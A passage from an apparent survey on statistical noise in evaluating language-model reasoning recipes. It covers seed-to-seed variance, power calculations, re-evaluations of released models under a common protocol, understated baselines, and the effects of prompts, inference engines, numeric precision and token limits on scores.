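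That remedy is limited for questions about reasoning because it ranks recipes by prediction error on the Pile, which contains GitHub code. A model trained on code will tend to predict that part of the Pile better, whether or not it reasons better. Models trained at such a low learning rate also learn little, and may be too weak to score above chance on a reasoning test.

The models that Magnusson and colleagues released could show more directly whether the effect of code changes sign as models grow. Two of their recipes use the same corpus with and without code, with equal numbers of training tokens at each size. The models are too small to settle the effect on hard mathematics, because they solve so few of the problems. Aryabumi and colleagues compared their 470-million-parameter models only on tests where every model beat chance. This is sensible, but it limits small experiments to easy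 reasoning, and Zhao and colleagues found the largest losses on some of the hardest tests.

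## Repeated training runs: how far scores move when the recipe stays the same

Neither Aryabumi and colleagues at Cohere nor Zhao and colleagues report repeated training runs, so some of the score gaps they found between recipes may be no larger than the gap between two runs of the same recipe. Researchers can check this by training one recipe several times with different training seeds, keeping the data, settings, questions and scoring the same. The resulting spread in scores is the variation to expect without any change in recipe, so a claimed effect has to be clearly larger than that.

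### What one run per arm can detect

Let σ_T be the standard deviation of the scores that different runs of a recipe would get on an endless supply of questions. Suppose researchers train each of two recipes R times and give every model the same n questions, with K tries at each. If both recipes have the same σ_T, the variance of the gap between their average scores is

Var(D) = 2σ_T²/R + σ_Q²/n + 2σ_A²/(RnK)

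The first term is training noise. In the second, σ_Q² measures how much the difference between the recipes varies from question to question. In the third, σ_A² is the variance of a single answer. Runs of one recipe also differ in which questions they get right. The variance from this shrinks with more runs or more questions but not with more tries, and when K = 1 the third term can include it.

Adding more questions or more tries does not change the first term. The running example of models A and B had a question variance of 0.025 and a combined answer variance of 0.104. Suppose σ_T is 1 point. The table gives the three terms in squared percentage points, with one try per question.

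| Runs per arm | Questions | Training | Questions term | Answers | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 2.08 | 2.1 points |
| 1 | 5,000 | 2.00 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 1.5 points |
| 1 | 50,000 | 2.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.4 points |
| 5 | 500 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 1.1 points |
| 5 | 5,000 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.7 points |

The first tenfold increase in questions makes the comparison more precise, but the next adds almost no precision. Five runs per recipe on 500 questions give a more precise answer than one run per recipe on any number of questions. With single runs, the true gap would have to be about 4 points for an 80% chance of detecting it, even with unlimited questions. B's 3-point lead is 1.9 standard errors as a comparison of two finished models, but only 1.4 as a comparison of recipes, which has to include training noise.

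### One seed in three loses seven points

In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) taught three families of open models to reason in Greek. For weeks they compared data sets and training schedules by how the resulting models scored on 1,000 Greek questions in mathematics, common sense and logic. Then they trained one configuration of Alibaba's 36-billion-parameter Qwen3.6 three times, using LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the weights. The runs differed only in their random seed, which set the starting values of those matrices and the order of the data.

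| Training seed | Overall score | Logic score | Answers without the requested final line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 76.2 | 56.2 | 10% |
| 43 | 68.7 | 35.6 | 41% |
| 44 | 76.4 | 54.0 | 3% |

The 7.7-point range was larger than every effect of data or recipe they had measured, and they withdrew or corrected several conclusions. One concerned data selection, where they had predicted that a model trained on the 15,607 examples with the best-structured reasoning would score more than 2 points higher than one trained on the same number of random examples. The model trained on the selected examples scored 69.5, and the one trained on random examples scored 69.0.

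The usual error bar would not have shown how much the scores varied between runs. A test of this size has a 95% sampling interval of ±3.4 points, which corresponds to a standard error of about 1.7. The standard deviation between the three runs was 4.4, about two and a half times as large.

Most of seed 43's loss came from logic. Because the overall score averages the three domains equally, the drop in logic accounts for about 6.5 of the 7.6 points between this run and the average of the other two. At least part of the drop came from how the model answered. It often left out the line that the prompt asked for. The logic test also has three possible answers (true, false and unknown), and a model's tendency to choose one over another can shift. In one case, changing the seed cut the share of true statements that a model recognized as true from 84.7% to 17.3%, because it answered "unknown" instead.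 Results for the other two classes hardly changed. Anyone testing whether code improves logic could mistake this noise for a large change in reasoning.

It also means the standard deviation may describe the runs badly. Two runs nearly agree and one failed, so the recipe may fail occasionally rather than routinely vary by 4 points. Three runs are too few to distinguish these possibilities, or even to estimate the standard deviation precisely. Its 95% interval runs from 2.3 to 27.7 points if the scores follow a normal distribution.

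Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculated how many runs they would have needed. For 90% power, the number per arm is

R = 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ/δ)²

which gives 11 runs for their largest single-run effect, 6.3 points, and 40 for an effect of 3.2 points. Uncertainty about σ makes these figures very rough. Putting the ends of its interval into the formula gives anything from 3 to about 400 runs for the larger effect.

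The range is a vivid but poor measure of this variation, because it tends to grow as researchers add runs. The standard deviation is better, and comparing two runs means multiplying it by √2. With σ at 4.4, two single runs of the same recipe typically differ by about 6.2 points, so an effect of 6.3 points is unremarkable. These figures come from one configuration of one model, and other fine-tuning studies have found much less noise. *DASH* (2026), which trained each main configuration for mathematical reasoning with four seeds, reports standard deviations of 0.30 to 1.30 points on individual benchmarks. It gives none for the average across benchmarks, because a seed that does badly on one may do badly on all of them, and the separate figures don't show how much the errors cancel.

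### One recipe, opposite verdicts

Even when one run gives a narrow confidence interval, the next run can reverse the conclusion. Habibullah, Alshiekh and colleagues (2026), in *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence*, trained models to find a rewritten version of a mathematics problem among 117,088 documents. These models retrieve text rather than write it, but the same statistics apply. Two of the recipes differed mainly in the prompt that produced the training examples. One prompt closely paraphrased the benchmark's own prompt, and the other used a different style.

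With seed 42, the model trained on the different style led by 2.19 points, with a 95% interval of 1.48 to 2.89 from resampling the 15,000 test questions. With seed 44, the model trained on the paraphrased prompt led by 1.41 points, with an interval of 0.75 to 2.09. A team with only one of these runs would have reported a clearly significant winner, but the winner would have depended on the seed. The average difference over three seeds was 0.34 points, much smaller than the variation between seeds.

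Both intervals were correct for the models compared. Resampling questions shows how the result might change with other questions, but it uses the same two trained models. Habibullah and colleagues therefore resampled both runs and questions for their main comparison, with eight seeds per arm. *Logical Equivariance in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses a similar method for puzzles and warns that a few seeds limit its precision. Resampling three runs understates the variance between runs by a third on average, and resampling eight understates it by an eighth, because each resample can only repeat values from the original runs.

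Seeds can also change which method comes out ahead when researchers compress a trained model so that it needs fewer resources to run. Some compression methods use a calibration run that has its own random seed. In five of the eight comparisons in *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which of the two methods was better depended on the seed. The ranking by five-seed averages was stable in six of the eight, and the other two both involved GSM8K.

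Lu, Zhu and Clark (2026), in *Outcome-Routed Distillation and Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Language Models*, found a similar reversal in a 26-billion-parameter model that generates text by repeatedly refining a block of it. They trained one recipe twice, changing only the seed, and compared each result with the same baseline on 608 mathematics problems. In the fastest generation mode, the first run scored 1.48 points below the baseline, which was not a significant difference, while the second scored 3.95 points below, which was significant. Both comparisons used paired tests, so pairing doesn't prevent a change of seed from changing the conclusion.

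The two runs differed by as much as 1.9 points on tool-calling, in which the model must write a correct function call. Two of the recipes in the study differed by only 0.16 points on that test. Lu and colleagues are cautious about comparing these gaps because the 1.9 points come from a different recipe, but one run of each isn't enough to tell which of the two recipes is better.

The mathematics runs differed by up to 2.47 points, or 15 problems out of 608. Two equally skilled models that typically disagree on about a fifth of the problems would differ by nearly 2 points on a test this short. The spread could therefore come from the runs getting different problems right, without any difference in overall skill. If so, a longer test would reduce it. This doesn't explain the reversal that Habibullah and colleagues found, which persisted over 15,000 questions.

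The machine also affected scores. The same untrained baseline solved between 399 and 412 of the 608 problems on different machines, a range of 2.14 percentage points. Hardware is part of the evaluation protocol, so this variation comes from measurement, not training. Comparing arms on the same machine cancels any shift they share, and Lu and colleagues report only same-machine comparisons.

Some published effects are no larger than the noise from resampling a model's answers. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) examines a method that trains a model to imitate a copy of itself that is given the solution. The researchers trained with seed 42 by default and used seeds 1024 and 65536 in robustness checks. Their mathematics test has 120 competition problems, and each model answers every problem eight times. Before any training,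 changing only the evaluation seed made one model's score vary between 33.96% and 35.31% and another's between 62.19% and 63.54%. Both gaps equal 13 correct answers out of 960.

Averaged over five models, the method raised accuracy by 0.9 points when it trained on the first 256 tokens of each answer and lowered it by 1.0 when it trained on the first 1,024. These averages are steadier than a single score, but the changes are still too small to interpret without repeated training. Repeated training is also needed to interpret an odd result in which a small model did better after its teacher copy was shown wrong answers (42.2%) than after it was shown the right ones (39.9%). Li and colleagues sensibly conclude only that correct answers don't consistently help. Seed noise can't explain their largest effects, such as the drop from 34.69% to 1.98% after self-distillation in a 4-billion-parameter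 model that had already learned from worked solutions.

### Effects larger than the noise

Some differences between recipes are large enough to detect despite seed noise. Goudarzi and colleagues found that models scored 10.8 points higher on average when trained on problems that shared the test's solution method than when trained on problems that shared its topic. The difference was positive for all 15 combinations of five models and three seeds.

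| Training seed | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3-8B | DeepSeek-Math-7B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | +15.8 | +10.1 | +11.4 | +9.5 | +7.4 |
| 17 | +16.5 | +11.4 | +10.4 | +9.1 | +9.6 |
| 27 | +16.2 | +9.9 | +8.8 | +8.8 | +7.5 |

Within a model, the standard deviation between seeds is about 0.9 points, so the average effect is roughly twelve times as large. A second experiment with other topics and methods gave an average advantage of 14.3 points, and again all 15 contrasts were positive. The 30 contrasts are not independent, because the models in each experiment share training and test problems, but seed noise could not plausibly produce this pattern.

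The design also removes much of the noise. Goudarzi and colleagues crossed two topics with two methods, which gives four sets of problems, and trained a separate model on each. A model trained on combinatorics problems solved by double counting shares a method with one test set and a topic with another, so it contributes one score to the method-matching average and one to the topic-matching average. If a seed makes that model 3 points worse on everything, both averages fall equally and the difference between them stays the same. Only a seed that helps on one test set and hurts on another can change that difference.

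Researchers also have to decide what to do with runs that fail. When Goudarzi and colleagues repeated the first experiment with a single seed, training all the weights, the Mistral model did not converge and its advantage was only 0.5 points. They left this run out of the average and reported it separately. That is reasonable for judging what a model can learn from the training data, but a developer who wants to know what results to expect from a recipe should count its failures. Dropping seed 43 from the Greek experiment would likewise make that recipe's scores look almost noiseless.

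A recipe can also lower scores consistently across seeds, even if the size of the loss varies. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026), five models were each trained with three seeds, and all scored below the models they started from. On one benchmark, a model fell from 75.8% to 72.1%, 73.5% and 70.2%. In Lu and colleagues' study, the recipe whose mathematics result changed with the seed improved tool-calling in both runs, by 16.4 and 18.2 points.

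One accuracy effect in the Greek study may also be real. Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained six models on reasoning examples alone and nine on a sequence that ended with ordinary conversation mixed in. The first group averaged 73.6 and the second 66.7, and a test that shuffles the group labels gave a p-value of 0.0008. However, the 15 models were the project's past runs, and the two groups used different mixtures of data versions. Shuffling labels only within each version left 16 arrangements. The observed one ranked second, giving a p-value of 0.125. The order also reversed on OpenAI's smaller open model, where each recipe was run once. The 6.9-point gap is better evidence than any single pair of runs in the project, but a repeat that balanced the data versions across groups could still overturn it.

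### Pretraining

All of these experiments start from a pretrained model and repeat only the later training. That suits a claim about fine-tuning data, but a claim about code in pretraining also needs separate pretraining runs, because a base model that happens to be strong in logic passes that strength on to every version fine-tuned from it. *Logical Equivariance in Diffusion Language Models* makes this distinction and doesn't count its fine-tuning seeds as pretraining seeds.

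In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) measured the spread in scores across ten 7-billion-parameter models that they pretrained from different seeds. They found that researchers can often reduce the variance at this size by asking the model to complete a sentence instead of choosing a lettered option. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) adds 45 runs to an existing family of models, making ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Training was generally very consistent, though a few runs were outliers.

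In Magnusson and colleagues' runs, scores had a standard deviation of up to 2 points at a billion parameters. With a standard deviation of 2 points, single runs of two equally good recipes would typically differ by 2.8 points. Even with a standard deviation of 1 point, they would differ by 1.4, close to the 1.7-point lead of Ma and colleagues' code arm on law. This noise adds to the uncertainty from the questions.

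Agreement between different models can partly make up for a lack of repeated seeds. All four of Zhao and colleagues' smaller models, each trained separately, did worse in mathematics when their data included pure code. Petty and colleagues trained with five seeds per mixture, so their results are easier to trust on this point.

Scores also move within a single run. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) measures a benchmark's noise by how much a model's score varies between neighbouring checkpoints, and its signal by how well the benchmark separates better models from worse ones. Benchmarks with a higher signal-to-noise ratio were more reliable for choosing between recipes at small scale. Because scores vary between checkpoints, a difference between the last checkpoints of two runs may reflect when training stopped rather than which recipe is better.

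### When a second run costs too much

The usual objection to repeating a large run is the cost. Ettinger and colleagues' largest model cost $2.75 million to train once, and Kirouane and Petrocheilos could not afford 11 runs per arm even for fine-tuning. A developer who will sell only one model may also not care how a second run would have turned out, and has good reason to test the finished model thoroughly. But that testing doesn't help a developer choose a recipe for the next run, or help a researcher support the claim that code improves reasoning.

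A team could instead repeat small runs. If training data grows in proportion to model size, a 150-million-parameter run uses about 1/44 of the computation of a 1-billion-parameter run, so training five small models per recipe would take far less computation than training one large one. This approach assumes that both the effect and the noise carry over to the larger size. The effect often does, as the 80% agreement in Magnusson and colleagues' experiments suggests. The noise is harder to extrapolate on difficult benchmarks, because variation in small models' guesses is little help in predicting how larger models will differ once they can solve some of the problems.

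Averaging checkpoints takes even less compute, because the run has already produced them, and Heineman and colleagues found that it made comparisons more reliable. It reduces only the short-term wobble in a run's score. Suppose chance also has a lasting effect on the score, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and the wobble has one of 0.6, for a combined standard deviation of 1 point. Averaging five checkpoints with independent wobbles reduces this to 0.84 points, and averaging a hundred would still leave 0.80. The benefit is smaller in practice because neighbouring checkpoints have nearly the same weights, so their wobbles are not fully independent. Treating five checkpoints as five runs would hide the lasting effect entirely, because all five share it.

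A team can also borrow a noise estimate from a recipe that has been trained many times. Habibullah and colleagues borrowed theirs from an arm trained with eight seeds. On the hardest part of their benchmark, the benchmark's own prompt beat a close paraphrase by 1.48, 4.34 and 3.61 points with three seeds. The average lead of 3.14 points is 6.3 standard errors by the borrowed estimate, but only 3.7 by the spread of the three differences, because the paraphrase recipe was noisier than the eight-seed arm. With so few runs, 3.7 standard errors gives a one-sided p-value of 0.034. Habibullah and colleagues therefore put more weight on the benchmark's own prompt having won with every seed.

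Lu and colleagues show that an estimate of run-to-run variation from one recipe can be badly wrong for another. Three runs of an earlier recipe had varied by only 0.16 points on 608 mathematics problems, but their new recipe varied by 13 to 15 times as much on the same problems. Anyone who applied the earlier figure to the new recipe would have treated half-point differences as real.

With a limited budget, it is better to train every recipe a few times and pool the variation within recipes. After three runs of one recipe, the true standard deviation could be between about half and six times the estimate. Three runs of each of four recipes narrow this range to between 0.7 and 1.9 times, because the estimate uses eight independent comparisons within recipes instead of two. Pooling assumes that the recipes are about equally noisy, but the team can check whether one recipe's scores clearly vary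 more than the others'. Repeated runs also make occasional failures easier to catch. If a third of a recipe's runs fail, as one of the three did in the Greek experiment, a single run would miss the problem two times out of three, and three runs would miss it about 30% of the time.

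## Re-evaluations of released models under one protocol

Many developers release their models, so researchers can download a group of them, test them all under one evaluation protocol and see which published gains reappear. This costs far less than training every recipe several times, which few teams can afford. In the notation of the first section, using one protocol makes m′ equal to m, which removes the third bracket from the gap D.

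Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, re-evaluated released models on mathematics under one protocol. They first listed the test settings used for 21 published models. The number of tries per question ranged from 1 to 64, the limit on answer length from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens, and the temperature from 0 to 0.7. Temperature controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. The software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T, then rescales the results so they add up to one. For example, a temperature of 0.5 changes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 to 0.69 and 0.31. At temperature 0, called greedy decoding, the software always takes the most probable token.

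### How far one model's score moves

Hochlehnert and colleagues first tested nine models, six with 1.5 billion parameters and three with 7 billion, changing only the evaluation seed. They ran each model 20 times on AIME 2024 (30 competition problems), AMC 2023 (40 easier problems) and MATH-500. They report that scores had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points across seeds. The 15 is probably the range between the highest and lowest scores, because the standard deviation on 30 independent questions can't exceed 9.1 points, even if the model has a 50% chance of answering each one correctly. None of the standard deviations in their later AIME results is above 8.9.

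With a standard deviation of 5 points, two runs of the same model would still typically differ by 7 points, or two problems on AIME. Hochlehnert and colleagues therefore recommend averaging at least ten runs on small tests, which reduces the standard error of one model's score to about 1.6 points. The gap between two such averages has a standard error of 2.2 points, so a true gain must be about 6 points to have an 80% chance of being detected. Detecting a 2-point gain with the same probability would take roughly 100 runs per model, and the result would apply only to those 30 problems.

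Varying the temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 changed scores by up to 15 points. Higher temperatures tended to give better but more variable scores. Varying top-p, which restricts sampling to the most probable tokens whose probabilities together reach a chosen total, changed scores by up to 8 points. Low limits on answer length lowered scores because the software cut models off before they had answered. Instruction-tuned models did best when the question came with a mathematics prompt in the chat format they were trained on.

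Scores also varied with hardware. Across five computing clusters, AIME scores varied by up to 8 points for one 1.5-billion-parameter model and 6 points for a 7-billion-parameter model, even after averaging over seeds. Some of this is sampling noise, since five ten-run averages of a single model would typically span about 4 points even on identical hardware.

The comparison of test frameworks, the software used to run the benchmark and score the answers, is weaker evidence. One model scored 26.6% in both frameworks, while another, s1.1-7B, scored 22.2% in one and 17.7% in the other. With three runs of 30 problems each, that gap is four answers out of 90, which could easily be chance.

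### Which gains survived

For the main comparison, Hochlehnert and colleagues ran every model on the same type of rented machine with the same test framework, using ten seeds for AIME and AMC and three for the other tests. Other teams had made nine of the models by applying reinforcement learning to the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, which the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled, meaning trained on reasoning written by its much larger R1 model. The table shows five of the nine. The fourth column divides the gain on AIME 2024 by its standard error, calculated from the published standard deviations, and the last column averages all six tests.

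| Model | AIME 2024 | Gain | Gain in standard errors | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled starting model | 28.7 | | | 48.4 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 | +2.6 | 0.9 | 49.0 |
| II-Thought | 32.0 | +3.3 | 1.4 | 51.5 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 | +6.0 | 2.6 | 50.3 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 | +7.6 | 3.7 | 52.9 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | +8.3 | 3.2 | 53.0 |

The Open-RS team had reported gains of 10 to 15% on AIME, AMC and another competition test. Under the common protocol, none of its three models was significantly better than the starting model. This removes the evidence for a large gain, but the training may still have helped a little, since ten runs are usually too few to detect a gain of 2 or 3 points.

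Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that only DeepScaleR made robust, significant gains. They call FastCuRL's gains modest and take its smaller gains on the newer AIME 2025 as a sign of overfitting to older tests. The data hardly justify different verdicts on the two models. Their averages across six tests differ by only 0.1 points. On AIME 2025, FastCuRL beat the starting model by 4.7 points (2.3 standard errors), and DeepScaleR beat FastCuRL by 3.3 points (1.8 standard errors).

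One of their charts also uses too strict a test. It shows the improvements within the range of the starting model's individual runs, and they infer from this that the new models are not significantly better. But an average over ten runs varies much less than a single run. DeepScaleR's average is only 1.7 standard deviations above the starting model's typical run, yet its gain is 3.2 standard errors.

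Reinforcement learning did more for models without prior instruction tuning. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Math base model with 7 billion parameters scored 64.3% on MATH-500, and three versions trained with reinforcement learning scored 76.5%, 76.9% and 79.4%. Alibaba's instruction-tuned version scored 82.9%, and Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning remains superior, with one exception. But on AIME 2024 the instruction-tuned version scored 15.7%, below both the base model (20.7%) and the three reinforcement-learning versions (22.7% to 30.7%). The exception, Open Reasoner Zero, trails its instruction-tuned rival on Minerva, 31.6% to 34.9%.

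The re-evaluation results were most favorable for supervised fine-tuning on reasoning written by larger models. A general 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 12.3% on AIME 2024, and the models fine-tuned from it scored 19.0% (s1.1), 30.5% (OpenThinker) and 53.0% (OpenThinker2). These gains are much larger than the noise in the scores.

### What reinforcement learning adds

A higher score on single tries can mean that a model solves new problems, or that it more reliably solves problems it could already sometimes solve. Allowing several tries helps to separate these. With one try per problem, DeepScaleR led its starting model by 9.0 points on AIME 2024, but the lead fell to 0.2 points when a problem counted as solved if any of ten tries succeeded. With the same change, s1.1's lead over its own starting model grew from 5.7 to 13.5 points. DeepScaleR's gain on AIME 2024 therefore seems to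 come mostly from solving problems more reliably, although it still led by 2.2 points with ten tries on AIME 2025.

A later controlled study, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), suggests that this isn't a general limit of reinforcement learning. It reports gains that persist even with 128 tries per problem, but only when pretraining has left room for improvement on the task and the training problems are at the edge of what the model can do. The paper uses this to explain why earlier studies disagreed. Those that found no such gains had mostly tested standard mathematics and coding, which pretraining already covers well, while those that found gains had used artificial tasks that pretraining barely covers. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested only mathematics, so their conclusion applies best to small models on familiar kinds of problem.

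### Baselines measured too low

If researchers test the starting model badly and the trained model well, the training will seem to have worked. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu checked seven widely discussed papers on reinforcement learning for this problem. They compared each paper's scores for its starting model with official figures or with those of Hochlehnert and colleagues, and found that most of the papers had considerably understated the starting model's performance. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model did when measured correctly. Likely causes of the understated scores included the wrong prompt format, poor extraction of answers, unsuitable temperatures and low limits on length.

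Hochlehnert and colleagues first examine *Spurious Rewards*, which reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved by 21.4 points on MATH-500 when training rewarded its answers at random, against 28.8 points with correct rewards. The paper's baseline score was about 49%, but they measured 64.3% for the same model. Measured from the higher baseline, the gain from random rewards falls to about 6 points and the gain from correct rewards to about 13.

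This correction is weak because it compares scores obtained under different protocols. A protocol that adds 15 points to the untrained model's score might also raise the trained model's score. Both need to be tested under the same protocol, but outsiders could not do this because the papers' trained models had not been released. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran that check on three other versions of this model and found gains of 12 to 15 points, so a gain of about 13 points from correct rewards is believable. This evidence does not settle whether random rewards help at all.

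Chandak and colleagues also argue that, whatever the exact numbers, if a better prompt and answer parser raise the untrained model's score as much as reinforcement learning does, the training may have taught the model little more than the test's format. In *Mirage or Method*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examine several of the same surprising claims, including that training on a single example can work as well as training on a whole data set. They attribute the conflicting conclusions to model–task alignment, roughly how well the starting model already suits the task.

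### Prompts and marking

Gu and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Sclar and colleagues in which changes to formatting and worked examples altered accuracy on a task by as much as 80%. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact* that much of this sensitivity comes from how answers are scored. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. Under likelihood scoring, Google's Gemma-2 scored from 25% to 90% on ARC-Challenge depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When the model wrote its answer freely and a second language model judged it, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. The average correlation between model rankings under different prompts rose from 0.30 to 0.92 for the same four models.

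The two methods differ in more than how answers are marked, so the stability could also come from letting the model write its answer. A strict but well-designed program can also produce rankings as stable as a judge's. On MATH, stability was 0.96 both with a judge and with a program that checked whether two expressions were mathematically equal.

Prompts still matter for hard questions. Human markers checked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. On ARC-Challenge, 86% of questions got the same mark every time, but only 52% did on GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions. These changes in marks may cancel out in the average score, but a paired comparison of two models would show more questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong.

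A judge can also add noise. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 complete runs of one model configuration on 95 tool-using tasks, with scores from 57.9% to 76.8% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If the marks on the 95 tasks were independent, the standard deviation could be at most about 4.7 points. With only 23 runs, the excess could be chance, but the judge may also have been stricter in some runs than others, because it wrote new marking criteria each time.

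Two packages can measure different things under the same benchmark name. *SafetyRepro* (2026) describes running one model through three common packages, with nominally identical settings, on tests of truthfulness and bias. The packages scored different things, and one of them compared the probabilities of a fixed list of answers. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) compares official results with local reruns question by question, and found two problems that an average score would have hidden. On one benchmark, the official and local runs used different questions drawn from the same recipe. On another, the official records contained empty answers from one model, each marked as zero.

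Gu and colleagues' OLMES standard is meant to settle such choices in advance. It fixes the prompt wording, five hand-picked worked examples per benchmark and a rule for correcting for answer length. The best rule depends on the benchmark. Dividing an answer's score by its number of characters worked best for all 15 models on HellaSwag, while comparing the answer's probability with and without the question worked best for all 15 on OpenBookQA. OLMES therefore uses one rule per benchmark, which lowers scores by at most about 1 point compared with picking the best rule for each model.

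### Engines, hardware and rounding

The software that runs a trained model, called an inference engine, can also change its score. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five models on five engines and a reference implementation, using the same weights, prompts, hardware and greedy decoding. DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model scored 78.5% on GSM8K with the reference implementation and 61.9% with the Ollama engine.

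Two hidden defaults explain most of that gap. Ollama added an extra start-of-text marker to the prompt, and removing it raised the score by 7.4 points. Ollama also applied a repetition penalty, which lowers the probability of tokens the model has already used. This is a bad idea in mathematics, where solutions have to repeat numbers and symbols, and switching it off raised the score by 11.7 points. The two gains add up to more than the original gap, so they must overlap or combine with other effects.

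Rankings were more stable than scores. The models kept the reference order in 19 of 20 combinations of engine and benchmark, mostly because their scores were far apart. The exception was on GPQA-Diamond, where one model led another by five questions out of 198 with the reference implementation and trailed by one with another engine. Neither gap is close to statistically significant. The choice of engine is more likely to change the ranking when the models being compared have similar scores, as they usually do in a study of training recipes.

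It would help if researchers always named the engine they used to run their models. Pape and colleagues identified 9,018 conference papers from 2023 to 2025 that ran models locally. Of the 2,257 papers without code, only 36% named their engine.

Leaving an engine on its default settings is worse still. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference Backend* (Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues, 2026) lists the defaults of five common engines. One stops after 16 new tokens, three stop after 20, and Ollama has no limit. A model told to reason step by step would barely have begun after 20 tokens. With matched settings and greedy decoding, the variance between engines fell to 39% of what it was under defaults. The remaining differences depended on the model. Compared with the reference, vLLM changed Llama's scores by 0.1 points on average and Qwen's by 2.5. Running both arms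 of a comparison on the same engine therefore doesn't guarantee that its effects cancel. The study tested models of about a billion parameters on facts and social bias, so the effects may differ in size for reasoning.

Even with one engine, greedy decoding is not fully repeatable, because computers round numbers and the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In BF16, a popular 16-bit format, the next number after 1 is about 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 and then adding 0.0027 gives 1, because each result is rounded down. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding this to 1 gives 1.0078. Graphics processors split sums differently depending on their type, their number and how many questions they handle at once. If two candidate tokens are almost equally probable, rounding can change which one ranks first, and everything the model writes afterwards can then change.

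Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death*, measured the effect across 12 hardware configurations. For DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, greedy scores on AIME 2024 had a standard deviation of 9.15 points in BF16 and zero in FP32, a 32-bit format. The BF16 figure is larger than the 6.3 points Hochlehnert and colleagues found for the same model across evaluation seeds. A single greedy run in BF16 may therefore be no more repeatable than a single random one, though greedy decoding is reputed to be deterministic. On the 500 questions of MATH-500, the standard deviation was only 1.0 point.

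Averaging over repeated tries removes most of the problem. With random sampling in BF16, the model's AIME average varied between configurations by 1.7 points with 16 tries per question and by 0.4 points with 64. Seed noise of 6.3 points per run would by itself produce variation of about 1.6 points with 16 tries and 0.8 with 64. In this experiment, the hardware seems to have changed individual answers without making the model better or worse overall.

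Yuan and colleagues recommend either many random samples or a single greedy run in FP32. FP32 takes twice the memory and running time of BF16, so they also offer a method that stores the weights in 16 bits and calculates in 32, which uses 34% less memory than full FP32. Du, Khan and Zhou (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, propose a method that needs less computation because it recalculates only the last layer, and only when the top two tokens are nearly tied. It made outputs in two 16-bit formats agree more often, but not when eight or more questions were processed at once.

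### Room to finish the answer

For models that reason at length, the limit on answer length can determine which model scores highest. Guedes de Souza and Panisson (2026), in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them*, tested four models with limits from 64 to 4,096 tokens. On GSM8K, Meta's Llama-3.3 70B led OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B by 62.4% to 48.6% at 256 tokens. At 4,096 tokens, GPT-OSS scored 94.9%, the highest of the four. On GPQA-Diamond at 512 tokens, the smallest model came first with 21.2%, which is below chance, because unfinished answers counted as wrong.

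Leaving out unfinished answers creates another bias. On MATH-500 with a 4,096-token limit, GPT-OSS led with about 71% on all questions, but Alibaba's Qwen-3 32B led with 86.7% on the questions that all four models finished. Those questions are probably easier than the rest, and the slowest model largely determines which ones are included. The first ranking is more useful to a developer who must stop at 4,096 tokens, but finding out which model reasons better requires a higher limit.

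Guedes de Souza and Panisson also found that models got between 3% and 19% of questions right at a lower token limit but wrong at a higher one, even counting only finished answers. They attribute this to overthinking, but rounding differences between runs, of the kind that Yuan and colleagues measured, are a more likely cause. Decoding was greedy and the limit only set where the software stopped the model, so a model that had finished within 1,024 tokens should have written exactly the same answer with a limit of 4,096.

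*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) describes a cleaner method. Six models wrote their answers once, under a 256,000-token limit that had no practical effect, and the researchers then applied the lower limits to those same answers. Accuracy still fell at markedly different rates across models as the limit tightened, and run-to-run differences couldn't explain this.

The token limit can also affect comparisons between training recipes. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) compares CARE, a recipe that favours short reasoning, with the standard reinforcement-learning method GRPO. CARE mostly did as well as GRPO or better at low limits, and its advantage tended to shrink as the limit rose from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens. On one recent competition test, it led at every limit. Testing only at the lowest limit could have made an advantage in brevity look like one in reasoning.

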